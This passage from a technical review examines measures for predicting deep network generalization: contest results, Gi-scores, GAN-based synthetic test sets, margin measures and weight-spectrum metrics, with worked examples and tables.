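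Their three final submissions differed in the weights. They scored 33.67, 40.9 and 41.8 on the leaderboard, and 9.16, 9.25 and 10.16 on the hidden tasks. (Their own report gives the last score as 10.6, but Mouton gives 10.16.) A score of 10.16 would correspond to about 69% of pairs in the right order. An eight-point gain on the leaderboard thus came with a gain of about one point on the hidden tasks.

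Mouton, drawing on the organizers' review of the contest, *Methods and Analysis of The First Competition in Predicting Generalization* (2021), reports that the winning solution's score fell 41% between the development phase and the hidden tasks, and the runner-up's fell 76%. The runner-up's figure is the drop from 41.8 to 10.16, but the winner's figure is misleading.

Natekar and Sharma's tables show that the 41% drop, from 38.9 to 22.92, compares two different measures, each the team's best in one phase of the competition. The 38.9 was a margin-based measure's average score on Tasks 4 and 5. That measure fell to 13.9 in the other phase, a loss of 64%. The 22.92 was the score of their clustering-and-blending product, which hardly fell from its average of 23.9 on Tasks 4 and 5.

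The corrected figures don't make leaderboards look any more reliable. Anyone who had chosen among the team's measures by their scores on Tasks 4 and 5 would have picked the wrong one. Only the three final submissions and the hidden tasks showed that the mediocre measure was steadier, and it was steadier only on average, since it scored zero on Task 1.

Overfitting is a fairly convincing explanation for the runner-up's collapse. According to Mouton, the organizers found measures based on altered images especially prone to it, because an alteration that is informative for one dataset may not be for another, and because some of the networks had trained on altered images. A network trained on flipped and cropped images will handle flips and crops well whether or not it generalizes well in other respects. Natekar and Sharma had raised the same problem in defence of blending.

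Other entrants also had trouble finding one measure that worked for all tasks. *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (2020) measured how well networks tolerate noise and reported that the most predictive measure changed from task to task.

### Perturbation response curves

On December 17, 2020, the organizers released the networks from all phases, and other researchers soon reported higher scores on them.

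Schiff and colleagues extended the winners' blending test, which had used only equal mixtures of two images. Two networks can have the same accuracy on equal mixtures but different accuracies when the second image's share is smaller. So Schiff and colleagues gradually raised that share, α, from 0 to 0.5 and recorded the network's accuracy at each step. They call the curve of accuracy against α a perturbation response curve.

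They then reduced the curve to one number with a formula borrowed from the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. Rescale α to a variable *t* that runs from 0 to 1, let *A*(*t*) be the accuracy, and let *C*(*t*) be the area under the accuracy curve up to *t*. An ideal network keeps an accuracy of 1 throughout, so its *C*(*t*) equals *t*. The Gi-score is the area between the ideal line and the real one, as a share of the area under the ideal line:

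$$\text{Gi}=\frac{\int_0^1 \big(t-C(t)\big)\,dt}{\int_0^1 t\,dt}$$

Suppose one network's accuracy falls steadily from 100% to 50% as blending increases, while another's drops to 50% at the slightest blending and stays there. Both networks have 50% accuracy on equal mixtures, but their Gi-scores are 0.17 and 0.5, respectively.

With blends from one class, the Gi-score averaged 23.57 on the hidden tasks. Schiff and colleagues got their best overall result by combining it with the accuracy on equal mixtures. The combination averaged 24.18 on the hidden tasks and 23.62 on all eight tasks, but it requires a collection of networks because it uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the two scores vary most across the collection. Somebody with a single network could use only the plain Gi-score.

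The improvement from 22.92 to 24.18 is small, and Schiff and colleagues tried many variants. The combined measure scored only 0.04 on Task 1. Another variant scored 24.84 on Task 1, but 1.64 on Task 4 and 2.13 on Task 7.

### Synthetic test sets

Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, took a much more direct approach, generating a substitute for the test set that the forecaster lacks. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns to produce new images that resemble its training images. Zhang and colleagues trained one on each task's training set, used it to generate labelled images, and measured every classifier's accuracy on them. The predicted gap is the training accuracy minus the accuracy on these synthetic images.

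Zhang and colleagues tried this on six tasks, and on four of them it beat everything the contest's top three teams had submitted. It scored 62.62 on Task 1, where the winning measure scored zero, and 30.25 and 33.51 on Tasks 8 and 9. They left out Oxford Flowers and Oxford Pets because those training sets were too small and uneven for standard GAN training, so the method has no hidden-task average to compare with 22.92.

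The method can also estimate accuracy directly instead of only ranking networks. Zhang and colleagues tested this on DEMOGEN, an older collection of 756 trained networks, using the unadjusted synthetic accuracy as the prediction. It explained between 93% and 99.5% of the variance in real test accuracy, depending on the set of networks. They found this surprising because GANs often reproduce only part of the variety in their training data, and they knew of no theory that fully accounts for it. They did find that the generated pictures lay closer to the test pictures in the classifiers' own representations than the training pictures did.

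Zhang and colleagues' method is hard to call an internal measurement, because it doesn't look at the classifier's weights or hidden layers any more than an ordinary test does. Mouton doubts that it counts as a generalization measure at all because, although useful in practice, it doesn't connect generalization to any characteristic of the network. Mouton made the same objection with Theunissen and Davel in *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023).

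The same objection applies in part to the runner-up and to the blending tests, which on input images also use only the network's predictions. A blending test does provide some geometric information, because it shows whether the midpoint between two cat images lies on the cat side of the decision boundary. The clustering index, by contrast, requires looking inside the network. The contest was meant to find properties of networks that explain generalization, but much of the success went to methods that approximate a test set.

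### Tuning on the hidden tasks

Once the organizers had published the hidden tasks, researchers could adjust a measure until it did well on them. Mouton points out that the later papers don't report separate scores for the development and hidden tasks, and don't mention holding out either group while designing the measure. The measures' settings might therefore suit only these 550 networks.

The contest scores are not entirely reliable either, because each team had three attempts. Aithal and colleagues used theirs to try different weights. Natekar and Sharma used theirs to test three distinct measures and published all the results. Mouton considers those three scores the only truly reliable ones. That seems right for each measure on its own, although 22.92 is still the best of three scores.

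The worry is more serious for Schiff and colleagues, who compared many variants and won by about a point, than for Zhang and colleagues, who did no tuning on the contest's tasks and used a GAN that others had already trained for CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues' advantage on CIFAR-10 may come from the type of GAN they used, which they say was designed with such images in mind.

### What the contest left out

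Every test image in the contest came from the same source as the training images, so the scores are no evidence about generalization to data from a different source. Jiang and colleagues had mentioned one such case, self-driving cars in new environments, as a reason to care about generalization.

Schiff and colleagues partly did this by training their own VGG and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, then testing them on images that they had randomly rotated, shifted horizontally or vertically, or recoloured. The Gi-score, computed from training images altered in the same way, beat two simpler summaries of accuracy on altered images in 14 of 16 comparisons. For example, on rotated SVHN images it scored 54.11 for residual networks, against 47.24 for plain accuracy on rotated training images.

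This required knowing in advance what kind of shift to expect. Another problem with the comparison is that the score did not treat the degree of alteration in the training images as a known hyperparameter. A third of the networks had trained on fully altered images, a third on mildly altered ones and a third on unaltered ones, so a measure could do well just by detecting which networks had trained on rotated images.

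The contest also covered a narrow range of architectures. None of the networks had skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layers that follow, so the contest excluded residual networks and transformers. The organizers said they hoped to add residual networks, and perhaps a track for transfer learning, in a later edition. All 550 networks were trained from scratch to classify images no larger than 32 by 32 pixels. Today a developer is more likely to start from a large pretrained model, and a good score in the contest is little reason to trust a measure on such a model.

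Recent researchers have often gone back to training their own networks. *Flatness After All?* (2025) uses three small architectures trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) also uses a new set of models, with several architectures and training procedures, some of them pooled. Training new networks avoids tuning on the contest's published answers, but it also prevents direct comparison of a new measure's score with 22.92.

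## Margins: distance from the data to the decision boundary

Researchers have also used the contest's networks to test a much older idea, that a network generalizes well if its decision boundaries lie far from its training data. If the nearest boundary is 5 units from a training picture of a cat, no change smaller than 5 units can make the network classify it as a truck. New pictures of cats differ somewhat from the training pictures, so a network whose boundaries are farther from its training data should classify more of the new pictures correctly.

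Learning theory supports the idea that larger margins predict better generalization in linear classifiers such as the support vector machine, but in deep networks, whether they do depends on where one measures the distance and in which directions.

### Output, hidden and input margins

"Margin" has three meanings in this literature, as Mouton explains. The output margin of a training example *x* with correct class *y* is the lead of the correct class's score over its closest rival:

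$$f_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y} f_j(x)$$

This is a difference between scores, and anyone can read it off the network's outputs. The input margin is a real distance, the length of the smallest change δ to the pixels that makes the correct class tie with another one:

$$\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|_2\quad\text{such that}\quad f_y(x+\delta)=f_j(x+\delta)\ \text{for some } j\neq y$$

A hidden margin is the same kind of distance, but measured from the example's representation at some layer, with the remaining layers acting as the classifier. A ten-layer network therefore has many margins for each example, and a large margin at one layer doesn't guarantee a large margin at another.

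### The first-order estimate

Finding the exact distance to the curved boundary of a deep network is computationally intractable. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, use an estimate that treats the boundary as flat. Let *i* be the correct class and *j* a rival. The gradient of a score is the vector of its slopes, one for each pixel, and for a small change δ

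$$f_i(x+\delta)\approx f_i(x)+\nabla f_i(x)\cdot\delta$$

The same holds for *j*. The two approximate scores tie when

$$\big(\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f_j(x)\big)\cdot\delta=-\big(f_i(x)-f_j(x)\big)$$

Many changes satisfy this equation. The shortest one points directly against the difference of the gradients, because any sideways movement adds length without bringing the scores closer together. Each unit of movement in that direction reduces the lead by the length of the gradient difference, so the distance is

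$$d(x)=\frac{f_i(x)-f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f_j(x)\|_2}$$

For example, a linear classifier with two inputs might compute a "cat" score of 4*x*₁ + 5*x*₂ and a "truck" score of *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 5. At the point (3, 4) the scores are 32 and 12, so the output margin is 20. The gradients of the two scores are (4, 5) and (1, 1). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the distance to the boundary is 20/5 = 4. Moving 4 units in the direction opposite to the gradient difference leads to the point (0.6, 0.8), where both scores are 6.4.

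The estimate is exact for a linear classifier, but it can be far from the true distance in a deep network, because the slopes change between the data point and the boundary.

### Why margins need rescaling

Multiplying both scores in the example by ten raises the output margin to 200 without changing any answers. The distance to the boundary stays at 4 because the gradients also grow tenfold. Raw output margins are therefore a poor basis for comparing networks.

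In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and again with random ones. A network can memorize random labels but cannot predict new ones better than chance. Even so, the two networks' raw output margins looked similar. When they divided the margins by a number they call the spectral complexity, the network trained on random labels had clearly smaller ones.

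The main ingredient of spectral complexity is the product, over all layers, of the most that each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. This product limits how fast the scores can change as the input moves. A big lead in a network whose scores change slowly guarantees that the boundary is far away, while the same lead in a network with steep scores guarantees little. The bound that Bartlett and colleagues proved has this form:

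$$\Pr[\text{error}]\;\le\;\widehat{R}_\gamma+\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\|X\|_2\,R}{\gamma\,n}\ln W+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\epsilon)}{n}}\right)$$

The term $\widehat{R}_\gamma$ is at most the share of training examples whose output margin is γ or less. *R* is the spectral complexity, *n* the number of training examples, ‖*X*‖₂ the overall size of the inputs and *W* the width of the widest layer. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − ε, and the Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. A network gets a low bound if nearly all its examples have margins above a threshold γ that is large relative to *R*. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that the bound would be invalid without *R*, because scaling up the weights would allow an arbitrarily large γ.

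However, distinguishing networks trained on true labels from those trained on random labels is an easy test. Among networks that had all learned true labels, the spectral measures in the 2019 study by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues mostly ranked the generalization gaps in reverse order.

Rescaling a network's weights can also change its hidden margins without changing its outputs. In a network with the ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative values with zero, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves the outputs the same. But the representation between the two layers becomes ten times as large, and so does every distance in it. In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) correct for this by dividing each hidden margin by the spread of the representations at that layer,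 which is the square root of the summed variances of all the coordinates. If rescaling turns a margin of 4 and a spread of 2 into a margin of 40 and a spread of 20, the ratio is still 2.

### Predicting the gap from hidden margins

Jiang and colleagues trained the 756 networks of the DEMOGEN collection for this study. They measured each network's margins on correctly classified training images, at the input and at three hidden layers. They summarized the margins at each of these four places with five numbers: the median, the two quartiles, and two values marking the ends of the distribution, excluding outliers. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the generalization gap from the logarithms of the resulting 20 numbers.

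They fitted the formula on nine tenths of the networks in a set, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested it on every network. The scores below are R², the share of the variation in the gap that the predictions account for. Always guessing the average gap would score about 0.

| Networks | Number | Gaps, in points | All 20 numbers | Without rescaling | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
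| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 1 to 35 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 6 to 13.5 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Residual, CIFAR-100 | 324 | 1 to 75 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The same kind of formula, based on Bartlett and colleagues' spectrally normalized output margins, reached 0.70 on the convolutional networks. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a single layer isn't enough. Their results support this strongly for the residual networks on CIFAR-10 but only weakly for the other two sets.

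These scores are high, and they are for predicting the size of the gap, not just ranking the networks. But fitting the formula requires a couple of hundred similar networks with known gaps. The networks in the study were also unusually varied. To get a wide range of gaps, Jiang and colleagues trained some of the convolutional networks with 20% wrong labels and penalized the weights of others so heavily that they could not fit the training data. Some of the accuracy may come from telling such networks apart from normal ones, which is easier than ranking the normal ones.

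The contest was a harder test because an entry had to compute a single number from each network without any fitting. Natekar and Sharma averaged the five summary numbers. On the two public tasks, this average had a CMI score of 39.95 for the networks trained on house numbers and 1.87 for those trained on CIFAR-10.

### Constrained margins

Input margins predict very little by themselves. Their apparent advantage is that all networks in a task receive the same images, so the margins need no rescaling and nobody has to choose a layer.

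Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, think this is because almost every training image has a boundary close by, but usually in a direction in which real images never vary. In MNIST, for example, the pixels along the border of the image are always black. A network might change its answer if someone turned the border grey, but no test digit has a grey border, so that decision boundary will never cause an error on the test set.

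Their remedy is to search only in the directions in which the training images vary most. Principal component analysis finds these directions. If the rows of a matrix *P* are the leading components, the estimate becomes

$$d_P(x)=\frac{f_i(x)-f_j(x)}{\|P\,(\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f_j(x))\|_2}$$

In the two-number example, suppose that the data vary mainly along *x*₁. Then only the first coordinate of (3, 4) counts, and the constrained margin is 20/3, or about 6.7, compared with an unconstrained margin of 4. The constraint can't make the margin smaller, because it only reduces the set of directions in which the distance can be measured.

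Mouton and colleagues repeat the estimate to get closer to the real boundary. Each time, they take a quarter of the suggested step and compute new gradients there, keeping every pixel within its possible range, until the distance settles. This is a variant of DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for the smallest change to an input that makes a network misclassify it. The measure is the average distance over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images. For CIFAR-10, the search uses only five components, although each image consists of 3,072 numbers.

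### Scores on the competition's tasks

The table gives Kendall's tau between the average margin and test accuracy. The hidden-margin columns use the first hidden layer alone and the average over all layers.

| Task | Training images | Constrained | Plain input | First hidden layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 2 | SVHN | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
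| 4 | CINIC-10, with batch normalization | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 5 | CINIC-10, without it | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 6 | Oxford Flowers | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 7 | Oxford Pets | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 8 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| 9 | CIFAR-10, with altered copies | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| **Average** | | **0.66** | **0.24** | **0.51** | **0.42** |

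On average, constrained margins put about 83% of pairs in the right order, but on Task 5 only about 61%.

Plain input margins seem to predict generalization even less well when the distance is estimated more accurately. When Mouton and colleagues replaced the first-order estimate with the more accurate DeepFool search, the average tau for plain input margins fell from 0.24 to 0.09, while the average for constrained margins rose from 0.58 to 0.66. Greater accuracy therefore helps only when the margin measures a distance relevant to generalization. The results for different components support this. On Task 1, directions further down the list of components gave steadily worse rankings and eventually reversed ones.

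How well hidden margins predict generalization depends heavily on the layer where they are measured. On Task 1, the last hidden layer has a tau of 0.83, the best of any layer choice. On Task 5, its tau is 0.01, while the first layer reaches 0.54. The first layer's average of 0.51 overstates how well hidden margins predict generalization, because Mouton and colleagues picked that layer after seeing how all the options did. Nobody knows how to tell in advance which layer will work.

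Network depth also affects how constrained margins relate to accuracy. In Task 1, plotting accuracy against margin gives separate trends for networks with two convolutional layers and networks with six. Within each group, a larger margin goes with higher accuracy, but the same margin corresponds to different accuracies in the two groups. Four other tasks show the same pattern less sharply. A developer who had calibrated a minimum margin on shallow networks could not apply it to deeper ones. Mouton and colleagues found no single hyperparameter that explained why the measure is weak on Tasks 5 and 7.

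More encouragingly, no network in their plots had both a large constrained margin and poor accuracy for its task. They suggest that a larger constrained margin may always help, even where it doesn't fully determine how well a network performs.

The contest's own score, CMI, allows a comparison with other entries. These are averages over the four hidden tasks.

| Margin measure | Average CMI score |
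|---|---|
| Constrained input margin | 27.03 |
| Hidden margins of blended images (Natekar and Sharma) | 13.93 |
| Hidden margins of otherwise altered images (Natekar and Sharma) | 9.29 |
| Hidden margin, first layer | 8.35 |
| Hidden margin, rescaled by how tightly classes cluster (Chuang and colleagues) | 7.55 |
| Output margin, rescaled in the same way (Chuang and colleagues) | 6.48 |
| Hidden margin, all layers | 3.16 |
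| Plain input margin | 0.76 |

Constrained margins' score of 27.03 also beats the winning entry's 22.92 and Schiff and colleagues' 24.18. Mouton and colleagues report that they developed the measure on Tasks 1 to 5 only and used the same settings everywhere, which makes their score more trustworthy than most scores from after the contest.

It is still an average of very different results, which range from 12.60 on Oxford Pets to 51.46 on CIFAR-10. The ranking of the measures also changes between tasks. On Task 5, which wasn't one of the hidden tasks, the margins of blended images scored 34.57 and constrained margins scored 5.12.

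### Training for larger margins

If large margins cause good generalization, a training method that enlarges them should raise test accuracy. Elsayed and colleagues tried to enlarge margins by penalizing every training example closer to the boundary than a chosen distance, at the input and at hidden layers. On CIFAR-10, their method increased the average estimated distance of test images from the boundary to about 100, compared with about 70 after ordinary training.

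With all the training data and correct labels, the two methods had nearly the same test accuracy: 99.4% on MNIST, around 90% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on ImageNet.

The penalty did help when the data were noisy or scarce. With 80% of the MNIST labels scrambled, the best margin-trained network reached 96.4% accuracy and the ordinary one 93.9%. With only 68 training digits, the advantage was about 3.7 percentage points. Margins can therefore affect generalization. But with clean, plentiful data, Elsayed and colleagues made the margin over 40% larger without improving accuracy, so ranking these networks by margin would have led someone to expect a difference that did not appear.

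Adversarial training pushes the boundary away from the data by training a network on images that an algorithm has altered slightly to fool it. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, using 100 correctly classified test images. For each image, they searched for the nearest boundary, then for the nearest at right angles to that first direction, and so on through 50 directions. Adversarial training increased the distances and flattened the boundary. The training method affected distance much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did.

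Yet adversarial training can lower accuracy on ordinary images. Mouton and colleagues cite several studies that found this trade-off, and note that researchers still disagree about whether it is inevitable. Where it occurs, comparing the input margins of an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one gives the wrong answer about which generalizes better.

Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test of cause and effect in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*. They fixed the size of every layer's weights during training and used a loss that pulls each training example's output margin to a chosen value. This let them set the normalized margin (the output margin divided by the sizes of the weights and of the input) almost like a hyperparameter.

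With this control they produced "twin" networks. Both twins learned the same 500 correctly labelled digits with the same target margin, but one also had to learn 1,000 digits with random labels. The twins had similar margins on the 500 digits, but test accuracy was 81% for the twin trained only on those digits and 35% for the other. In another experiment, Farhang and colleagues reversed the result of Bartlett and colleagues by giving a network trained on random labels larger spectrally normalized margins than one trained on true labels.

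In ordinary training, however, the margin had a large effect. When small networks learned 1,000 correctly labelled digits, test accuracy rose with the target margin. Farhang and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model of very wide networks. In the model, a network's output on a new input has a part determined by the training data and a random part. Only the first part grows in proportion to the target margin, so the random part has a large influence on the answer when the margin is small. The model implies that averaging many small-margin networks should help as much as raising the margin, because averaging cancels the randomness, and their experiments agreed with this prediction.

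These experiments suggest that the margin is a reasonable gauge of generalization for networks trained in a similar, ordinary way, but is unreliable when a network has been trained to optimize the margin itself or when the training data contains bad labels. Bad labels are the greater worry for developers, who may not know the data contains them.

### Margins under distribution shift

All the scores so far are for test data from the same source as the training data. Mouton's thesis does not cover out-of-distribution data, and there is little direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether margins predict accuracy under a distribution shift. One exception is *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, which includes margins among its candidate measures.

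The basic argument for margins doesn't carry over to shifted data. A margin guarantees that changes below a certain size won't alter the network's prediction, but in deep networks that size is very small. In the ordinary network that Paiton and colleagues studied, changes large enough to cross the boundary were still hard to see in all 50 directions tested. Blurring a photograph or using another hospital's scanner changes an image far more than that. A network with larger margins might still cope better with such changes. Elsayed and colleagues found that training for larger margins made networks more resistant to random noise in images of digits, but researchers would need to show a benefit for each kind of shift.

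Most recent work on boundary distance and unfamiliar data aims instead to flag individual inputs. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes a method that takes the average distance from an input's representation to the class boundaries and divides it by the representation's distance from the centre of the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) searches for an altered input that crosses the boundary. Both methods work because familiar inputs tend to lie farther from the boundary than unfamiliar ones. They could serve as an alarm once a network is in service, but they cannot forecast its accuracy beforehand because they need the unfamiliar inputs.

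*STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026), the closest recent attempt at a real forecast, compares how much a model's outputs differ between two related images, such as X-rays of the same patient, with how much they differ between unrelated ones. It uses margins only in its theory, which *assumes* that error under shift falls as the gap between classes widens.

Mahbub and Biswas used a new measure to rank 44 chest X-ray models from images in the original source alone. The rank correlation with performance on three outside collections was between 0.84 and 0.86, but the models' ordinary scores on the original source predicted that performance at least as well, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.89. The measure added more information for 27 ImageNet models. Its correlation with accuracy on five shifted datasets was at least 0.90, and between 0.66 and 0.95 after Mahbub and Biswas controlled for ordinary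 ImageNet accuracy. No comparable result exists yet for constrained margins, although computing them takes only a minute or two per network.

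## Norms and spectra of the weight matrices

Measuring a margin requires training data, which people who download a pretrained model often lack because its developers didn't publish it. In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) tried to judge such models from their weights alone. If this worked, it would provide one of the easiest warnings to obtain. It is difficult because very different weights can compute the same function.

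### Four measures of size

The Frobenius norm of a layer is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Its spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. The distance from initialization is the Frobenius norm of the trained weights minus the starting weights. Computing it requires a copy of the starting weights, which downloaded models often don't include.

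The path norm describes the whole network. Take every route from an input to an output, multiply the squared weights along the route, add up the products and take the square root. (Researchers often divide these norms by the square root of the number of training examples as well.)

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

$$f(x)=1\cdot\max(0,\,3x_1)+1\cdot\max(0,\,4x_2)$$

The first layer has weights 3 and 4, and the second has weights 1 and 1. The Frobenius norm of all the weights is √(9 + 16 + 1 + 1), or about 5.2. Two routes connect the input to the output, so the path norm is √(3²·1² + 4²·1²) = 5. We then multiply the first layer by ten and divide the second by ten.

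| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the input (1, 1) | 7 | 7 |
| Frobenius norm of all weights | 5.2 | 50.0 |
| Spectral norm of the first layer | 4 | 40 |
| Path norm | 5 | 5 |

The output is also the same for every other input. The path norm doesn't change either, because each path passes through both layers and the factors of ten cancel.

### Heavy-tailed spectra

Martin and Mahoney study the shape of a weight matrix's spectrum rather than the size of the matrix. For a layer's matrix *W* with *N* rows, they compute the eigenvalues of *W*ᵀ*W*/*N*, which are large for directions that the layer stretches a lot. If the entries of *W* are independent random numbers, the eigenvalues usually stay within a limited range. Training introduces correlations between the weights, and some eigenvalues become much larger than the rest, which gives their histogram a long tail.

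The next step is to fit a power law to this tail, meaning a density proportional to λ<sup>−α</sup>. If α is 2, the density at 100 is a hundredth of the density at 10. If α is 4, it is a ten-thousandth, so the tail is much lighter. With *n* eigenvalues above a cutoff λ<sub>min</sub>, the standard estimate is

$$\alpha = 1+\frac{n}{\sum_{i}\ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})}$$

For eigenvalues of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and a cutoff of 1, the sum is about 4.16, so α is about 1.96. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of eigenvalues, and the WeightWatcher software chooses the cutoff that gives the closest fit. Multiplying the layer's weights by ten doesn't change α, because every eigenvalue and the cutoff grow by the same factor.

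According to the theory, a smaller α means a better model, down to a point. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives 2 to 4 as the range for well-regularized models, with lower values suggesting overfitting and higher values suggesting an under-trained layer. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) gives the theory's range as 2 to 6, which would include a layer with an α of 5 that the first range excludes. The power-law fit is also open to question, because other distributions can look like a power law on a logarithmic plot (*Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, 2022).

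To compare whole models, Martin and colleagues mostly use weighted alpha, which is the average over layers of α times the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue. Unlike α alone, it depends on the size of the weights. They compared several measures with the accuracies others had reported for public ImageNet models. The table gives Kendall's tau between each measure and accuracy, where −1 is a perfect score because smaller values of the measure should go with higher accuracy.

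| Series | Models | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | −0.79 | −0.93 | −0.93 |
| ResNet | 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| ResNet-1K (a larger collection) | 19 | −0.79 | −0.79 | −0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

These excellent scores come from an easy test. The five ResNets differ mainly in depth and the deeper ones are more accurate, so counting layers would also rank them perfectly. Only the set of 19 shows a clear advantage over the spectral norm. Ordinary norms also did well here, although several of them ranked networks backward in the 2019 study by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues. Martin and colleagues warn that norms can mislead when a model is poorly trained, for example on too little data, and they recommend the plain average of α for detecting such models.

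### Language models and the dispute of 2026

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, try to give the approach a statistical foundation. Mahoney is one of them. They start from a Bayesian quantity called the free energy, which is low when a network's learned features make the training labels probable. They then show that if the final layer fits the labels exactly with the smallest possible weights, the free energy can be computed from that layer alone, apart from terms that are equal for all models trained on the same data. With the best choice of one free parameter, it is

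$$F=\text{constant}+\tfrac12\log\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues}}{\text{geometric mean of the eigenvalues}}$$

Eigenvalues of 1 and 9 have an arithmetic mean of 5 and a geometric mean of 3. When two eigenvalues are equal, the two means are also equal and *F* is at its lowest. Heavier tails therefore don't always score better under the formula, and the full theory has an optimal heaviness.

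The rank correlation between *F* and accuracy was −0.71 for a large set of public image models. For six Pythia language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, it was −0.66 on a word-prediction test, and for six Qwen3.5 models it was −0.77 on a test of knowledge and reasoning. With only six models, a random ranking would do at least as well as the Pythia result about one time in 11, and as the Qwen result about one time in 20. Models within a family can also be ranked by size, since larger ones usually do better.

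The measure followed test error closely over the course of training, with correlations above 0.92, but only after Wilson and colleagues set its free parameter using the epoch with the lowest test error. A forecaster with no test data could not have done this, and setting the parameter without using test error gave poor correlations for the image models. The measure failed for vision transformers and for models that use dropout just before the final layer.

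Mason-Williams and colleagues reject the whole approach. They begin with the rescaling from the tiny network, which changes all the standard spectral measures except α. Their further claim that averaging over layers doesn't help is too strong, because Martin and colleagues average the *logarithms* of the norms, so multiplying one layer by ten and dividing the other by ten leaves the average unchanged. The claim does hold for weighted alpha whenever the two layers have different exponents.

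The objection from their experiments is harder to answer. They trained 100 small networks on handwritten digits, to an average accuracy of 96.8%, and the average α of every layer was between 3.8 and 4.8. Then they replaced the weights of one layer at a time, either with that layer's starting weights or with new random ones. Restoring a middle layer's starting weights lowered accuracy by less than 2 points but often moved α far outside the recommended range. When they put new random weights in any layer, accuracy fell to chance, yet the values of α were spread about as widely as before, and some stayed near 5.

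They repeated the random replacement on two public image networks (ResNet34 and a vision transformer) and two sizes of the public language model GPT-2. Kendall's tau between the replaced layer's α and the model's performance ranged from −0.09 to 0.004. Many of the damaged ResNets had a good α despite almost random accuracy, so α failed to detect the failure. It also gave false alarms for many of the vision transformers, which had a bad α but nearly full accuracy.

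The experiments show that α can miss severe damage, but they don't refute a correlation among normally trained models, because ordinary training would never produce these patched networks. Mason-Williams and colleagues also suggest that starting weights explain the correlation. Networks that start with a higher α tend to end with a higher one, and standard starting weights lead to the recommended range. When they held α fixed during training, networks with values of 18 to 20 did about as well as those with values of 2 to 6, although all did worse than ordinary networks.

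### Predictors trained on collections of networks

Given thousands of trained networks and their test accuracies, a learning algorithm can find which features of the weights go with high accuracy, without a formula from theory. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) did this in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* with 120,000 tiny convolutional networks, split equally among four image datasets. For each of a network's four layers, they summarized the weights and the biases (constants added to each unit's input) separately, using seven numbers: the mean, the variance, the minimum, the maximum and the three quartiles. They then used a model made of many small decision trees to predict test accuracy from the resulting 56 numbers.

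This model explained between 98.4% and 99.3% of the variance in accuracy on networks it had not seen, compared with 92% to 94% for the hyperparameters alone. However, many of the networks had accuracy close to chance, and these are presumably easy to identify. None of the collections showed overfitting, so training and test accuracy were nearly the same, and the model had learned to identify successful training rather than generalization.

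A predictor trained on networks for one dataset ranked the networks for another fairly well, with a tau of 0.60 to 0.80, although its estimates of the accuracy itself were often far off. Networks with new architectures were harder to rank. Unterthiner and colleagues applied a predictor to the 216 residual networks of the DEMOGEN collection, which are much larger and do overfit. Its tau with test accuracy was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32 for the three widths. Ranking the same networks by training accuracy gave 0.83, 0.77 and 0.64.

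Later predictors take the individual weights as input. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) turns a network into a graph, with a node for each neuron and an edge for each weight, and trains a second network to make predictions from the graph. Reordering the neurons within a layer changes neither the original network's outputs nor the prediction. To save memory, the method merges neurons into layers and layers into blocks.

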